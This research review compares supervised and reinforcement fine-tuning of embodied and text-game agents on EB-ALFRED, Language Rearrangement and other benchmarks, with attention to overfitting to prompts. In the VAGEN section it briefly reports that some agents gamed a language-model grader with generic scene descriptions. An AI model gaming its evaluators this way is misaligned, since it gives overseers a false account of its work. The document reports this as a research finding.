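In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SFT and then with online reinforcement learning in the EB-ALFRED simulator. They used the Base, Complex Instruction and Visual Appearance subsets for training and held out Common Sense and Spatial Awareness. They don't report results for Long Horizon. It is unclear whether the scores on the three training subsets come from the same tasks the model trained on.

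The SFT data start with 913 recorded attempts at EmbodiedBench tasks, to which GPT-4o added written reasoning at every step. Chen and colleagues also translated ALFRED's training demonstrations into EB-ALFRED's actions, so that "clean" became six steps, and checked the results in the simulator. From these they made about 48,000 exercises in which the model fills in a missing action or puts a shuffled plan in order.

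In the reinforcement stage, the model earns 4 points for completing the task and 1 for each new goal condition, and loses 0.5 for an invalid action. The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going, rather than comparing a group of answers. Chen and colleagues ran 15 rounds of 50 attempts, which is about five attempts per task if they covered the 150 training tasks evenly. Without SFT first, the model scored 0 on everything.

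They also trained the same supervised model with two other online methods, VAGEN and the older RL4VLM. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Base | Complex Instruction | Visual Appearance | Common Sense (held out) | Spatial Awareness (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68 | 66 | 52 | 44 | 50 |
| then ERA's reinforcement | 72 | 72 | 62 | 54 | 66 |
| then VAGEN's reinforcement | 70 | 70 | 58 | 38 | 28 |
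| then RL4VLM's reinforcement | 70 | 70 | 56 | 32 | 28 |

All three methods improved results on the training subsets by similar amounts. On the held-out subsets combined, ERA's reinforcement learning raised success from 47% to 60%, while VAGEN's lowered it to 33%. VAGEN's drop is barely statistically significant. ERA's gain is just below significance if the results are treated as independent, but it would probably be significant in a paired test.

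VAGEN's result is the clearest case so far of reinforcement fitting a model to its training tasks. A closer fit to the prompt template or the action names can't fully explain it, because the held-out subsets use the same ones, and a model that had only become better at those would have improved on all five subsets.

ERA's result is good evidence that reinforcement can also help with instructions left out of training. Since Common Sense mostly rewords Base tasks, the model had probably been trained on many of those tasks with plainer instructions. Spatial Awareness is the better test, and ERA gained more there.

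It is unclear why the methods differ so much. VAGEN's way of assigning credit to individual steps is not enough to explain the gap, because ERA with that component still scored 50% on the held-out subsets. With a reward for success alone, ERA scored 46%, slightly below its level before reinforcement. Adding points for goal conditions raised the score to 49%, adding penalties for invalid actions raised it to 47%, and adding both raised it to 60%. With only 100 tasks, such a large joint effect may be partly luck.

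The supervised data also affected how well the gains carried over. The next table gives average success rates, in percent, for four versions of ERA.

| SFT data | Training subsets, before and after RFT | Held-out subsets, before and after RFT |
|---|---|---|
| recorded attempts | 59.3 → 64.0 | 32 → 36 |
| attempts with added reasoning | 62.0 → 66.7 | 37 → 49 |
| exercises, then attempts | 63.3 → 70.0 | 39 → 42 |
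| exercises, then attempts with added reasoning | 62.0 → 68.7 | 47 → 60 |

The four versions scored almost the same on the training subsets. On the held-out subsets, reinforcement learning added 12 or 13 points when the attempts included reasoning and 3 or 4 points when they didn't. The training scores alone therefore gave no indication of which version would cope with new instructions.

### VAGEN in its own environments

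The VAGEN score on EB-ALFRED comes from Chen and colleagues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in five other environments. The scores are success rates, except for image reconstruction, where they measure similarity to the target.

| Environment | Untuned | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid | 0.14 | 0.74 |
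| Navigation to an object in 3D rooms | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| PrimitiveSkill, tasks for a robot arm | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Reconstruction of an image as SVG code | 0.54 | 0.79 |

These test-set gains are large, but each time the model was tested in the same kind of environment it was trained in, so they don't show whether the skill would carry over to a new prompt or simulator.

Wang and colleagues also varied the output format that they rewarded. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its success in Navigation fell to 0, below that of the untuned model. It reached 0.67 with free reasoning, and 0.79 when it had to describe the scene and predict the next state. The format can therefore affect what a model learns from reinforcement, as well as whether the software can read its answer.

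They also noticed two signs of narrowing. The model's answers became shorter and more alike during training, and some agents learned to give generic scene descriptions that received high scores from a language model without describing the actual scene.

### From EB-ALFRED to EB-Habitat

In the ORBIT paper, Wu and colleagues compare several trained planners on both household tests. WAP is a useful contrast to ERA and VAGEN because it was trained only with SFT, on demonstrations with added reasoning. The averages are percentages and exclude Long Horizon.

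| Model | Size | Training | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Habitat, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7B | none | 2.0 | 14.0 | 38 |
| WAP | 7B | SFT | 61.2 | 9.6 | 22 |
| VAGEN | 3B | SFT, then online reinforcement | 52.8 | 11.2 | 28 |
| ERA | 7B | SFT, then online reinforcement | 67.2 | 18.0 | 40 |

Almost all of the three trained planners' gains were specific to ALFRED. On EB-ALFRED they scored 51 to 65 points higher than the untuned model. On EB-Habitat their scores ranged from 4.4 points below the untuned model's to 4 points above, and with 250 tasks none of these EB-Habitat differences is significant.

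Neither of the simple explanations fits this well. Better instruction following should have helped in another simulator, and so should practice with the nearly identical template, although the untuned model had less to gain from such practice on EB-Habitat than on EB-ALFRED. The planners may mostly have learned ALFRED's actions, objects and task types.

The comparison gives some support for reinforcement over SFT. On EB-Habitat, ERA's 8.4-point lead over WAP is statistically significant, and ORBIT scored higher still, at 22.4%. But VAGEN also had reinforcement and was not significantly better than WAP. The comparison has no EB-Habitat scores for ERA or VAGEN before reinforcement, so ERA's lead could equally come from its supervised data.

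The rows are also less comparable than they look. VAGEN is a smaller model than the untuned one in the table. The RoboGPT-R1 team measured untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 16.8% on the same five EB-Habitat subsets. Against that baseline, VAGEN's result would be a loss of 5.6 points, though the baseline was measured with another team's prompts. Wu and colleagues list ERA as a 7B model with 67.2% on EB-ALFRED, whereas Chen and colleagues describe a 3B model with 65.2%. The EB-ALFRED scores in the VAGEN row match those of Chen and colleagues on every subset, but Chen and colleagues tested only on EB-ALFRED and a robot-arm benchmark, so the row's EB-Habitat scores probably come from a different team.

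Prompts may matter even more. ERA was trained to give one action at a time between special markers, while EmbodiedBench's standard prompt requires a whole plan in JSON. If a planner had to switch formats for EB-Habitat, the switch could have caused some of its failures there. Even the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 2.0% on EB-ALFRED in Wu and colleagues' table and 5.2% in Chen and colleagues', so small differences in scores between papers mean little.

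### Old baselines and newer models

ORBIT has the highest EB-ALFRED score of the trained planners discussed so far. RoboAgent averages 64.4% on the same five subsets, which is 8 points lower but better evidence of performance on new instructions.

These papers also claim leads over general models, but the general models they use for comparison are old. Wu and colleagues compare ORBIT with GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, both from 2024. The strongest general model in Xu and colleagues' comparison is Claude-3.7-Sonnet, from early 2025, which scored 67.7% without training for the test. A small planner that beats these models may still be well behind the general models of late 2026.

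*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tests nine newer models on ALFRED tasks, with up to eight rounds of answers and 120 simulator steps. On one task with a remote control and a lamp, Qwen-397B succeeded in five rounds, while Qwen-27B used all eight. The published examples are selected episodes, mostly with a different task for each model, so they can't be converted into success rates or compared with scores on EB-ALFRED, which allows only 30 steps.

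*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) uses EB-ALFRED in a way that would avoid some of these problems. It trains a model on examples of failure and correction, then tests on EB-ALFRED whether this training transfers to ordinary planning. Every model in the comparison gets the same instructions, images, actions, step limit and random seeds.

On ALFWorld, a general model can now match a trained planner without changing its weights. In *EmbodiSkill* (2026), GPT-5.2 repeatedly revised a written guide based on training attempts, and Qwen3.5-27B followed the guide at test time. Qwen3.5-27B completed 125 of 134 tasks (93.28%), apparently in the text version, where RoboAgent completed 126. Because Qwen3.5-27B is about nine times larger than RoboAgent's model, the two results don't isolate the effect of training. But they suggest that a capable model can learn much of what it needs for such a benchmark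 from a written guide.

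## LLaRP: reinforcement learning on a very large set of instructions

ORBIT, RoboGPT-R1, RoboAgent and ERA learned mainly from ALFRED's seven task types, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would follow other kinds of instruction. An earlier Apple paper, *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023), provides better evidence. The researchers generated 150,000 training instructions and trained an agent, LLaRP, on them using only reinforcement learning. They then tested it on 1,000 tasks, most of which used kinds of instruction kept out of training. They called the set of tasks Language Rearrangement, and EB-Habitat later drew its tests from it.

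### A frozen language model

LLaRP is built around LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023 whose weights Szot and colleagues kept fixed during training. LLaMA receives the instruction as text. At each step, a vision network, also fixed, turns the robot's camera image into a vector, and a small trained layer converts this vector into the form LLaMA uses for words. A second trained network takes LLaMA's internal output and assigns a probability to each of 70 actions, such as "pick(apple)" or "navigate(left counter)".

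LLaRP therefore never writes text. It doesn't complete JSON or look up action numbers, so practice with an output format can't explain its results, though it might explain those of a planner tested on EB-ALFRED. The drawback is that training has to connect LLaMA's knowledge to the actions from scratch. LLaMA may well associate "round red fruit" with apples, but the output network still has to learn when to choose "pick(apple)".

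The reward at each step is

r = 10 × success + 5 × subgoal − 0.1 × invalid − 0.01

where each word stands for 1 if that event happens at this step and 0 otherwise. The subgoals come from a software planner that solves every task in advance with full knowledge of the house. Suppose the agent puts an apple in the fridge in six steps, reaching two subgoals and trying one invalid action on the way. It earns 10 + 10 − 0.1 − 0.06 = 19.84. Any route to the goal earns the 10 points for success, whereas ORBIT's offline reward gives full credit only for the expert's route.

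### How templates produce 150,000 instructions

Each template combines a goal in formal logic, such as "an object of type X is on receptacle Y", with 11 ways of phrasing it in English. A program fills in the names, chooses a house with the right furniture and places objects in it. It discards any task the planner can't solve within 32 steps. The simulator uses the same logical goal to detect success, so nobody has to write a reward for each instruction.

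With 29 objects and ten places, the single template "Move a [object] from the [place] to the [other place]" gives 29 × 10 × 9 = 2,610 instructions. The training templates cover moving one or two objects, swapping two, finding an object, going somewhere, and opening or closing the fridge.

Szot and colleagues count 282 templates in Language Rearrangement and seven in ALFRED. They also say their benchmark has 18 times as many instructions, but they get this figure by counting ALFRED's demonstrations. Language Rearrangement has about six times as many instructions as ALFRED has human-written descriptions.

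### Results on each kind of new instruction

All the test sets use houses not seen in training. The table gives success rates in percent for LLaRP and three baselines. LSTM-Flan is a recurrent network that receives the instruction as a single vector from another pretrained language model, Flan-T5. "From scratch" has LLaRP's design, but with 2 billion parameters and no language pretraining. These two baselines learned by reinforcement from the same instructions as LLaRP. GPT-3.5 was not trained for these tasks and received no images, only text feedback about its location and failed actions.

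| Test set | Example | LLaRP | LSTM-Flan | From scratch | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar instructions** | | | | | |
| New Scenes | "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge" | 96 | 95 | 90 | 52 |
| **New wording** | | | | | |
| Instruction Rephrasing | "In the fridge, stow an apple" | 92 | 85 | 59 | 58 |
| Referring Expressions | "the round red fruit" for the apple | 26 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
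| Spatial Relationships | "the receptacle to the right of the kitchen counter" | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Context | a snack for someone "hungry for something sweet and healthy" | 34 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Irrelevant Instruction Text | a remark about a pear before the request for an apple | 32 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| **New behaviour** | | | | | |
| Novel Objects | "Find an orange and put it away in the fridge" | 95 | 83 | 58 | 61 |
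| Multiple Rearrangements | three objects to move, where training had at most two | 47 | 19 | 15 | 24 |
| Multiple Objects | "Put all the apples in the fridge" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional Instructions | one object to move if the fridge is open, another if it is closed | 39 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

LLaRP handled synonyms and changes of word order almost as well as familiar instructions. It also did well on Novel Objects, but for this test Szot and colleagues held out five objects, including the orange and the wrench, only from instructions to move a single object. The agent presumably encountered them in other instructions, since otherwise its output network could hardly have learned when to choose "pick(wrench)".

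LLaRP had far more trouble when the test described an object by its appearance. Its success rate fell to 26%, about the same as that of GPT-3.5, which was far behind on familiar instructions. In training, every object had only one name, and no instruction used spatial terms. An untrained LLaMA with 65 billion parameters achieved only 3%, so LLaRP made some use of its language model's knowledge. But training on 150,000 instructions did not make up for the lack of variety in how they named objects.

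Adding irrelevant text to an instruction is a particularly simple change because the request stays the same. LLaRP still succeeded on only 32% of these tasks, and it sometimes moved an object that the text never mentioned.

LLaRP had mixed results on the new behaviours. When asked to move three objects, it typically moved two, the most it had moved in training. Further training on 10,000 tasks of this kind brought it close to perfect within about 500,000 steps, compared with at least 50 million for the original training. The earlier failures therefore came from what the training covered, not from an inability to carry out such tasks.

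LLaRP's 39% success rate on Conditional Instructions is weak evidence that it can follow an "if". The fridge is open in half of these tasks, so an agent that always moved the first object named could succeed on up to half of them. Szot and colleagues report that LLaRP often failed to check the fridge. The 0% on Multiple Objects is harder to explain. They attribute it to the agent missing the second object, but some houses contain only one object of the right type, and an agent that moved just one object should have succeeded in those.

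LLaRP averaged 42% on the nine sets with new instructions, compared with 25% for LSTM-Flan and 22% for GPT-3.5. Half of LLaRP's average comes from the two easy sets, Instruction Rephrasing and Novel Objects, but it also led on the other seven, averaging 27% to GPT-3.5's 11% and LSTM-Flan's 8%.

The score for each set is less certain than its 100 tasks would suggest, because many tasks share a template and an agent may fail every task from the same template. In the Context set, for instance, LLaRP never picked up the right object when someone wanted to play a sport or clean up a spill. Replacing a few templates could have changed that score considerably.

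### Quantity, variety and pretraining

The from-scratch model completed 90% of tasks with training instructions but only 17% with new ones, so a large set of instructions is not enough for generalisation. The model was smaller than LLaRP and learned the training tasks slightly less well, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap between the two on new instructions. Much of LLaRP's ability to handle new instructions probably came from language pretraining. A version with LLaMA-13B scored 46%, though Szot and colleagues trained it only once.

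Szot and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning at several numbers of instructions. The imitation agent learned from demonstrations by a fully trained LLaRP. Reinforcement learning did better at every number, by the widest margin when there were few instructions. However, the reinforcement agent could attempt each task repeatedly, while the imitation agent had a single demonstration of it, so the two had the same instructions but different amounts of practice. They also did not vary the number of templates while keeping the number of instructions fixed, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity.

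Language Rearrangement still avoids two problems of the ALFRED studies. Its developers held out whole kinds of instruction from training, whereas ORBIT's supervised data included the test's own tasks. It also has 150 training instructions for every test task, so fitting the agent to particular test tasks is much less of a concern.

LLaRP used the same 70 actions, robot and simulator in training and testing, and one team wrote the templates for all its instructions. Its results therefore measure generalisation to new wording and new kinds of task, but not to new action names or a new interface.

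The rules were also lenient, since invalid actions had little consequence and an attempt ended automatically once the goal was met. In a stricter version, where any invalid action ended the attempt and the agent had to declare when it was finished, LLaRP's score on new instructions fell from 42% to 28%. Its score on training instructions fell from 99% to 56%, so most of the loss probably came from the task itself being harder to learn.

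### Later agents on Language Rearrangement

LLaRP's separate output network turned out to be a weakness. In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) trained a newer vision-language model with reinforcement learning and compared two ways of choosing an action. The model scored 42% with a separate network like LLaRP's and 51% when it wrote the action in words, such as "pick apple". A filter allowed only valid actions, so the model could not fail by writing in the wrong format. Writing actions in words probably helped because the model could use what it had already learned about the word "apple".

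The same group then compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning more directly. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, built GEA, a single model for robots, video games and phone interfaces. Its SFT data included 150,000 successful Language Rearrangement attempts by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. GEA completed 15.5% of tasks with new instructions in new houses after SFT, and 50.0% after a second stage that combined online reinforcement learning with more SFT.

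This is a much larger gain than reinforcement brought on EB-ALFRED. Without scores on familiar instructions, though, the 15.5% could mean either poor generalisation or a poor grasp of the basic task. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In a separate experiment on picking up objects, reinforcement raised a smaller model's success rate from 57% to 83%, while more SFT on the model's own successes lowered it.

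The gains were also largely limited to the three training environments where GEA used reinforcement learning. Its average score on all the others rose only from 69.5 to 70.5.

Researchers still use Language Rearrangement in 2026, but not always to test agents on new instructions. *Think Twice, Act Once* uses the sets with new wording and new behaviour. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports results only on New Scenes, where the instructions are familiar and LLaRP had already reached 96%.

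### Robot policies and reworded instructions

Vision-language-action models control a robot's movements directly, instead of choosing from a list of named actions. Two studies from 2025 let us compare supervised and reinforcement training on the same reworded instructions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Study | Training | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SFT | 78.1 | 67.2 |
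| Liu and colleagues | reinforcement | 93.8 | 89.1 |
| Fei and colleagues | SFT | 97.1 | 81.5 |
| Fei and colleagues | SFT, then reinforcement | 97.5 | 80.1 |

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA, an open model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, to put objects on a plate in a simulator. The supervised version learned from 16,000 demonstrations, enough that adding more no longer helped. The reinforcement version was trained first on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO. Every training instruction had the form "put [object] on [receptacle]". The test used 16 other phrasings, such as "on the [receptacle], put the [object]".

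The reinforcement policy lost 5 points with the new wording, and the supervised policy lost 11. The difference between these losses is about twice its standard error, which is only weak evidence with three random seeds. The reinforcement policy led by 22 points on the new wording, but it already had most of that lead on the original wording.

The test is also weak evidence of understanding, because the table held just one object and one plate, so a policy could succeed without using the instruction. When Liu and colleagues put two familiar objects on the table, the policies had to use the instruction to choose between them. The reinforcement policy grasped the right object in 82% of attempts and the supervised policy in 80%. The reinforcement policy still had a higher overall success rate, 75% compared with 61.5%, but mainly because it was better at completing the placement.

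*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this study as evidence that reinforcement learning improves "semantic" generalisation but needs more resources to train. That category covers new objects, receptacles and wording, and the largest gains came with unfamiliar objects. Liu and colleagues suspect that trial and error taught a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object, which would be an improvement in motor skill rather than in the use of language.

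In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from reinforcement learning when instructions were reworded. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a supervised model, and RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to it, on variations of LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks. Language models rewrote the instructions by adding distracting text, replacing names with descriptions or making the reasoning more complex. For example, a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food". On the final benchmark's 1,537 reworded tasks, the supervised model scored 79.5% and the reinforcement learning model 77.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Reinforcement learning had little room to help, since the supervised model already completed 97.1% of the original tasks.

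More varied supervised data did help. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned another version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with new wording, lighting, camera angles and other changes. This version scored 85.8% on reworded instructions, up from 81.0%, although the new wording was only one part of the added data.

They also tested whether OpenVLA-OFT used its instructions at all. On one group of tasks, its success hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go to the soup. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise reports models whose outputs stayed the same when the instruction was nonsense.

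A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any rewording test that leaves the correct action unchanged. Changing the goal while keeping the scene fixed better tests whether the policy follows its instructions. Language Rearrangement comes closer to this because its houses contain several objects and the instruction determines which ones the agent must move.

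## Measuring overfitting to the prompt in text-game agents

LLaRP's tests changed the instructions and kept the interface fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) changed the interface instead. They trained language models with reinforcement learning in two text games, then tested them on the same games with other prompt templates. They say an agent overfits to its prompt if it earns a significantly higher expected reward with the training template than with some other template that contains the same information.

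### Two games and five templates

BabyAI-Text is a small grid world in which the agent gets a goal, such as "go to the purple box", and a description, such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left". The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. TWC-Medium is a household game in which the agent tidies a room containing two or three objects, which takes some everyday knowledge, such as where a clean mug belongs. The game has an easier version, but untrained models already completed 73% to 90% of it.

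| Template | Layout |
|---|---|
| P0 | labelled lines for the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory |
| P1 | the same labels in another order |
| P2 | each part between an opening and a closing tag |
| P3 | running prose |
| P4 | new labels such as "What you need to do", another order and a context field; never used in training |

In TWC-Medium, P3 and P4 also share an introduction that tells the agent to look for things that are out of place, so P4 is not entirely new to a model trained on P3.

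The agent doesn't write an answer. A program computes the probability that the model assigns to the text of each available action and turns these into a choice:

π(a | prompt) = P(a | prompt)^(1/|a|) / Σ_b P(b | prompt)^(1/|b|)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in action a, and the exponent keeps long actions from being penalised for their length. The agent can't give an unreadable answer, so any drop in performance with a new template must come from choosing worse actions. The test therefore isolates action choice better than a similar one on EB-ALFRED would, but it leaves out formatting errors, which may matter a lot there.

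The main experiments used two sizes of Flan-T5 (78 million and 780 million parameters) and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. Each agent was trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds. Some agents were trained only on P0, and others on P0 to P3, alternating at random.

### How much of the gain survived

Before training, the Flan-T5 models completed at most 45% of TWC-Medium with any prompt template, and GPT-Neo at most 20%. After training on template P0 alone, both Flan-T5 models exceeded 90% with P0, and GPT-Neo reached about 85%. Scores were lower with other templates, and the largest drops were more than 30%, from P0 to P3 in TWC-Medium and from P0 to P2 in BabyAI-Text.

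These agents clearly overfitted to their prompt. Aissi and colleagues go further and suggest that fine-tuning made only superficial changes, but their averages don't support this for TWC-Medium. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over P0 to P3. (The last column uses their remedy, a contrastive loss.)

| Game and model | Untrained | Trained on P0 | Trained on P0 to P3 | P0 with contrastive loss |
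|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium, 78M | 28 | 80 | 88 | 94 |
| TWC-Medium, 780M | 38 | 83 | 87 | 89 |
| BabyAI-Text, 78M | 25 | 38 | 49 | 52 |
| BabyAI-Text, 780M | 41 | 63 | 85 | 82 |

After training on P0, the 78M model averaged 80% in TWC-Medium across the four prompt templates, up from 28% before training. It scored between 90% and 100% with P0, so it must have averaged between 73% and 77% with the other three. Most of the gain therefore carried over to templates the agent had never seen.

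Less of the improvement carried over to other prompts in BabyAI-Text. The 780M model reached 90% with P0 but averaged 54% with the other templates, only 13 points above its score before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that pretraining covers a good deal about tidying kitchens, whereas the model has to learn how to move around a grid from scratch.

Even when an agent succeeded with a new template, it could take longer. In one example, the 780M agent switched back and forth between two actions four times before proceeding with the task.

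Two larger models trained on P0 in TWC-Medium showed the same pattern. LLaMA-7B scored 90% with P0 and 72%, 75% and 79% with the other three prompts. Flan-T5 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 93% with P0 and 89%, 84% and 74% with the other three.

### Embeddings and saliency

To find the cause, the team looked at the models' embeddings, the vectors that represent a prompt inside the network. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The table gives average similarities for the 780M model in TWC-Medium.

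| Comparison | Untrained | Trained on P0 | Trained on P0 to P3 | P0 with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| different states, same template | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.939 |
| same state, different templates | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.812 |

The model grouped prompts by template much more than by content. Aissi and colleagues take this as further evidence of prompt overfitting. But the grouping was just as strong before training, so reinforcement didn't create it. It was also just as strong in the agent trained on all four templates, whose success rate was consistent across them. A network can represent two templates very differently and still choose the right action in both, so the grouping alone can't explain the losses.

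The second measure, saliency, estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the probability of the chosen action. In the untrained 78M model, the list of actions had the most influence with P0 and P2, which both put that list first, while the inventory had the most influence with P1. After the model was trained on P0, the goal had more influence than the action list with P0, but the influence of each part still varied by template.

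A goal with more influence on the agent doesn't mean that the agent follows instructions better, since the goal in the published TWC-Medium example is only "clean the Kitchen". Saliency patterns also stayed uneven after training on all four templates, although success was similar across them. In the early ALFRED agents, attention scores were a similarly poor guide to success.

### Contrastive regularisation

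The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that pulls together the embeddings of one game state in different templates. For a state s in templates i and j, and a different state s′, the term is

C = max(0, d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − d(sᵢ, s′ᵢ) + 1)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings. Suppose the two versions of s are 3 apart and the different state is only 0.5 away. The term is then 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. If training brings the two versions to within 0.4 and moves the other state to a distance of 2, the term drops to 0. Without the comparison to another state, the network could satisfy the loss by giving every prompt the same embedding.

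The full loss is

L = PPO loss + α × (average of C over all pairs of templates)

with α = 0.5. The agent plays only with P0, while a program rewrites the states it meets in the other three templates to compute C. If the early layers then produce similar embeddings for all four, the later layers can use what they learned from rewards with P0. The position of the loss matters. Applied to the embedding of the first token, it gave 93% success with P3, compared with 66% when applied to the average over all tokens.

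Both this method and ordinary training on several templates use P0 to P3, so P4 is the fairer comparison. The success rates (%) with P4 in TWC-Medium were as follows.

| Model | Trained on P0 to P3 | P0 with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77 ± 11 | 92 ± 2 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80 ± 6 | 86 ± 5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66 ± 2 | 76 ± 3 |

The contrastive loss did better with all three models, though for the 780M model its lead is about the size of the reported spread. The table has no P4 score for agents trained on P0 alone, so it doesn't show how much either method improved on that baseline. In BabyAI-Text the contrastive loss had no clear advantage over training on several templates, and the 78M agent's success still varied with the template.

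Aissi and colleagues also report that the contrastive agent learned more about its environment. On multiple-choice questions about household objects, it answered 63% correctly, compared with 50% for the agent trained on four templates and 49% for the untrained model. On counting objects in a described scene, the three scored 52%, 25% and 9%. However, the questions are in an unfamiliar format, so a model that depends less on its training template might answer them better without having learned more about the environment.

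Recent work on robot policies raises some doubt about the need for a special loss. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), supervised training on paraphrased instructions removed the drop in performance on new wording, and adding a loss for consistency between wordings brought no measurable benefit. This suggests trying varied prompts first, but it doesn't refute the contrastive method, because the added loss compares the policy's outputs instead of its embeddings.

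### Newer models

All of these models are small or old by current standards. Two 2026 studies examined similar questions in models roughly the size of the EB-ALFRED planners. Both concern tool use, where the model calls functions listed in its prompt, so tool names are the equivalent of action names.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, used either SFT or GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places using 12 tools. They then replaced one tool's name with a random code such as "Tool_a2fb". Depending on the tool, the GRPO agent kept 87% to nearly 100% of its accuracy, and the SFT agent kept 73% to 83%. Renaming all the tools at once would presumably have lowered accuracy more. Changing a keyword in the call format did not noticeably reduce either agent's accuracy.

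Changes to the question hurt the GRPO agent more. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original questions | Vague or colloquial wording | Irrelevant background added |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 29 | 21 | 14 |
| SFT | 82 | 78 | 75 |
| GRPO | 91 | 75 | 61 |

On questions with irrelevant background, GRPO still improved on the untrained model by 47 points, about three-quarters of its gain on the original questions. Some of the vague questions leave out information, so part of the drop on them may be unavoidable.

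Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, found even less sign of overfitting after reinforcement fine-tuning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on one tool schema, the definitions that tell the model which functions it can call and how. Success rose from 77% to 82% with that schema and by 2 to 11 points with 11 equivalent schemas, so the training schema had no special advantage. In contrast, SFT on the same schema lowered success with one of the others by 26 points.

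The GRPO model still performed poorly on schemas that had been hard for it from the start. When it had to look up a tool's arguments before each call, it succeeded on only about 13% of tasks. Training on a mixture of schemas raised this to 75%. On four existing benchmarks, though, such training helped almost exclusively with the kinds of schema changes used in training.

The difference from the text games may be due less to model size than to how much the models had left to learn. Qwen3-4B could already do most of the tasks and gained 5 points on its training schema, which left little room for overfitting, whereas the Flan-T5 models gained over 45 in TWC-Medium. ORBIT's reinforcement stage added 15 points, between the two.

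Scale doesn't remove sensitivity to the interface either. Liu, Tan and colleagues also tested two recent closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, and each model's success rate varied by 32 points between equivalent schemas.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) paraphrased 226 household-task goals from ALFWorld in 29 ways each to create ALFWorld-Para, a benchmark that changes the instruction but not the template. Success fell from 80.7% to 63.8%. Without a score from before reinforcement fine-tuning, it's unclear whether the model was already sensitive to paraphrasing or became so through training.

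On this evidence, a cosmetic change to the prompt template probably lowers a current model's performance after RFT less than it did for the models of 2024. EB-ALFRED planners may still be more vulnerable than the tool-using agents, because most of these planners first go through SFT with a fixed prompt. If SFT makes the model dependent on that prompt, a brief reinforcement stage may only strengthen the dependence.

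### A template swap for EB-ALFRED

An equivalent test for EB-ALFRED would keep the 300 tasks, the instructions, the images and the simulator, and change the rest of the prompt. In a partial precedent, *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) replaced 32 object names with synonyms in the simulator's text feedback on the Base subset. The share of goal conditions met fell from 55.3% to 30.0% for ReAct, a standard method of prompting a model to reason and act, and from 63.0% to 46.7% for WorldMind, which also uses stored experience. Some of this drop may have occurred because the simulator's action parser stayed the same, so an agent could read one name in the feedback but need another for its action.

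It would be better to leave object names alone, since they also occur in the instructions, and to rename the verbs consistently throughout the prompt. Four versions would separate the effects:

| Version | Template | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | standard | standard |
| B | new role text, rules and order of sections | standard |
| C | standard | new verbs ("grasp" for "pick up") and shuffled numbers |
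| D | as in B | as in C |

A small program would translate the new actions back into the ones the simulator accepts. Liu, Tan and colleagues validated their schemas by passing a known correct solution through each one and checking that it produced the original actions. The same check would work here with expert plans. General models not trained for EB-ALFRED should also attempt all four versions, with the worked examples translated to match. If they do much worse on D than on A, D is a harder prompt and not just an unfamiliar one.

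The models to compare are the same planner after SFT and after RFT. The quantity of interest is the share of the reinforcement gain that survives:

retained share = (RFT_D − SFT_D) / (RFT_A − SFT_A)

RFT raised ORBIT's score by 15.1 points with its standard prompt. Suppose ORBIT scored 50% on version D after SFT and 63% after RFT. It would have retained 13 of the 15.1 points, or 86% of the gain, so a closer fit to the prompt could explain only a small part of the gain. If the scores were 50% and 52%, it would have retained 13% of the gain, and most of the gain would depend on the prompt. The new template and verbs would also have to differ from those in ORBIT's separate RFT prompt.

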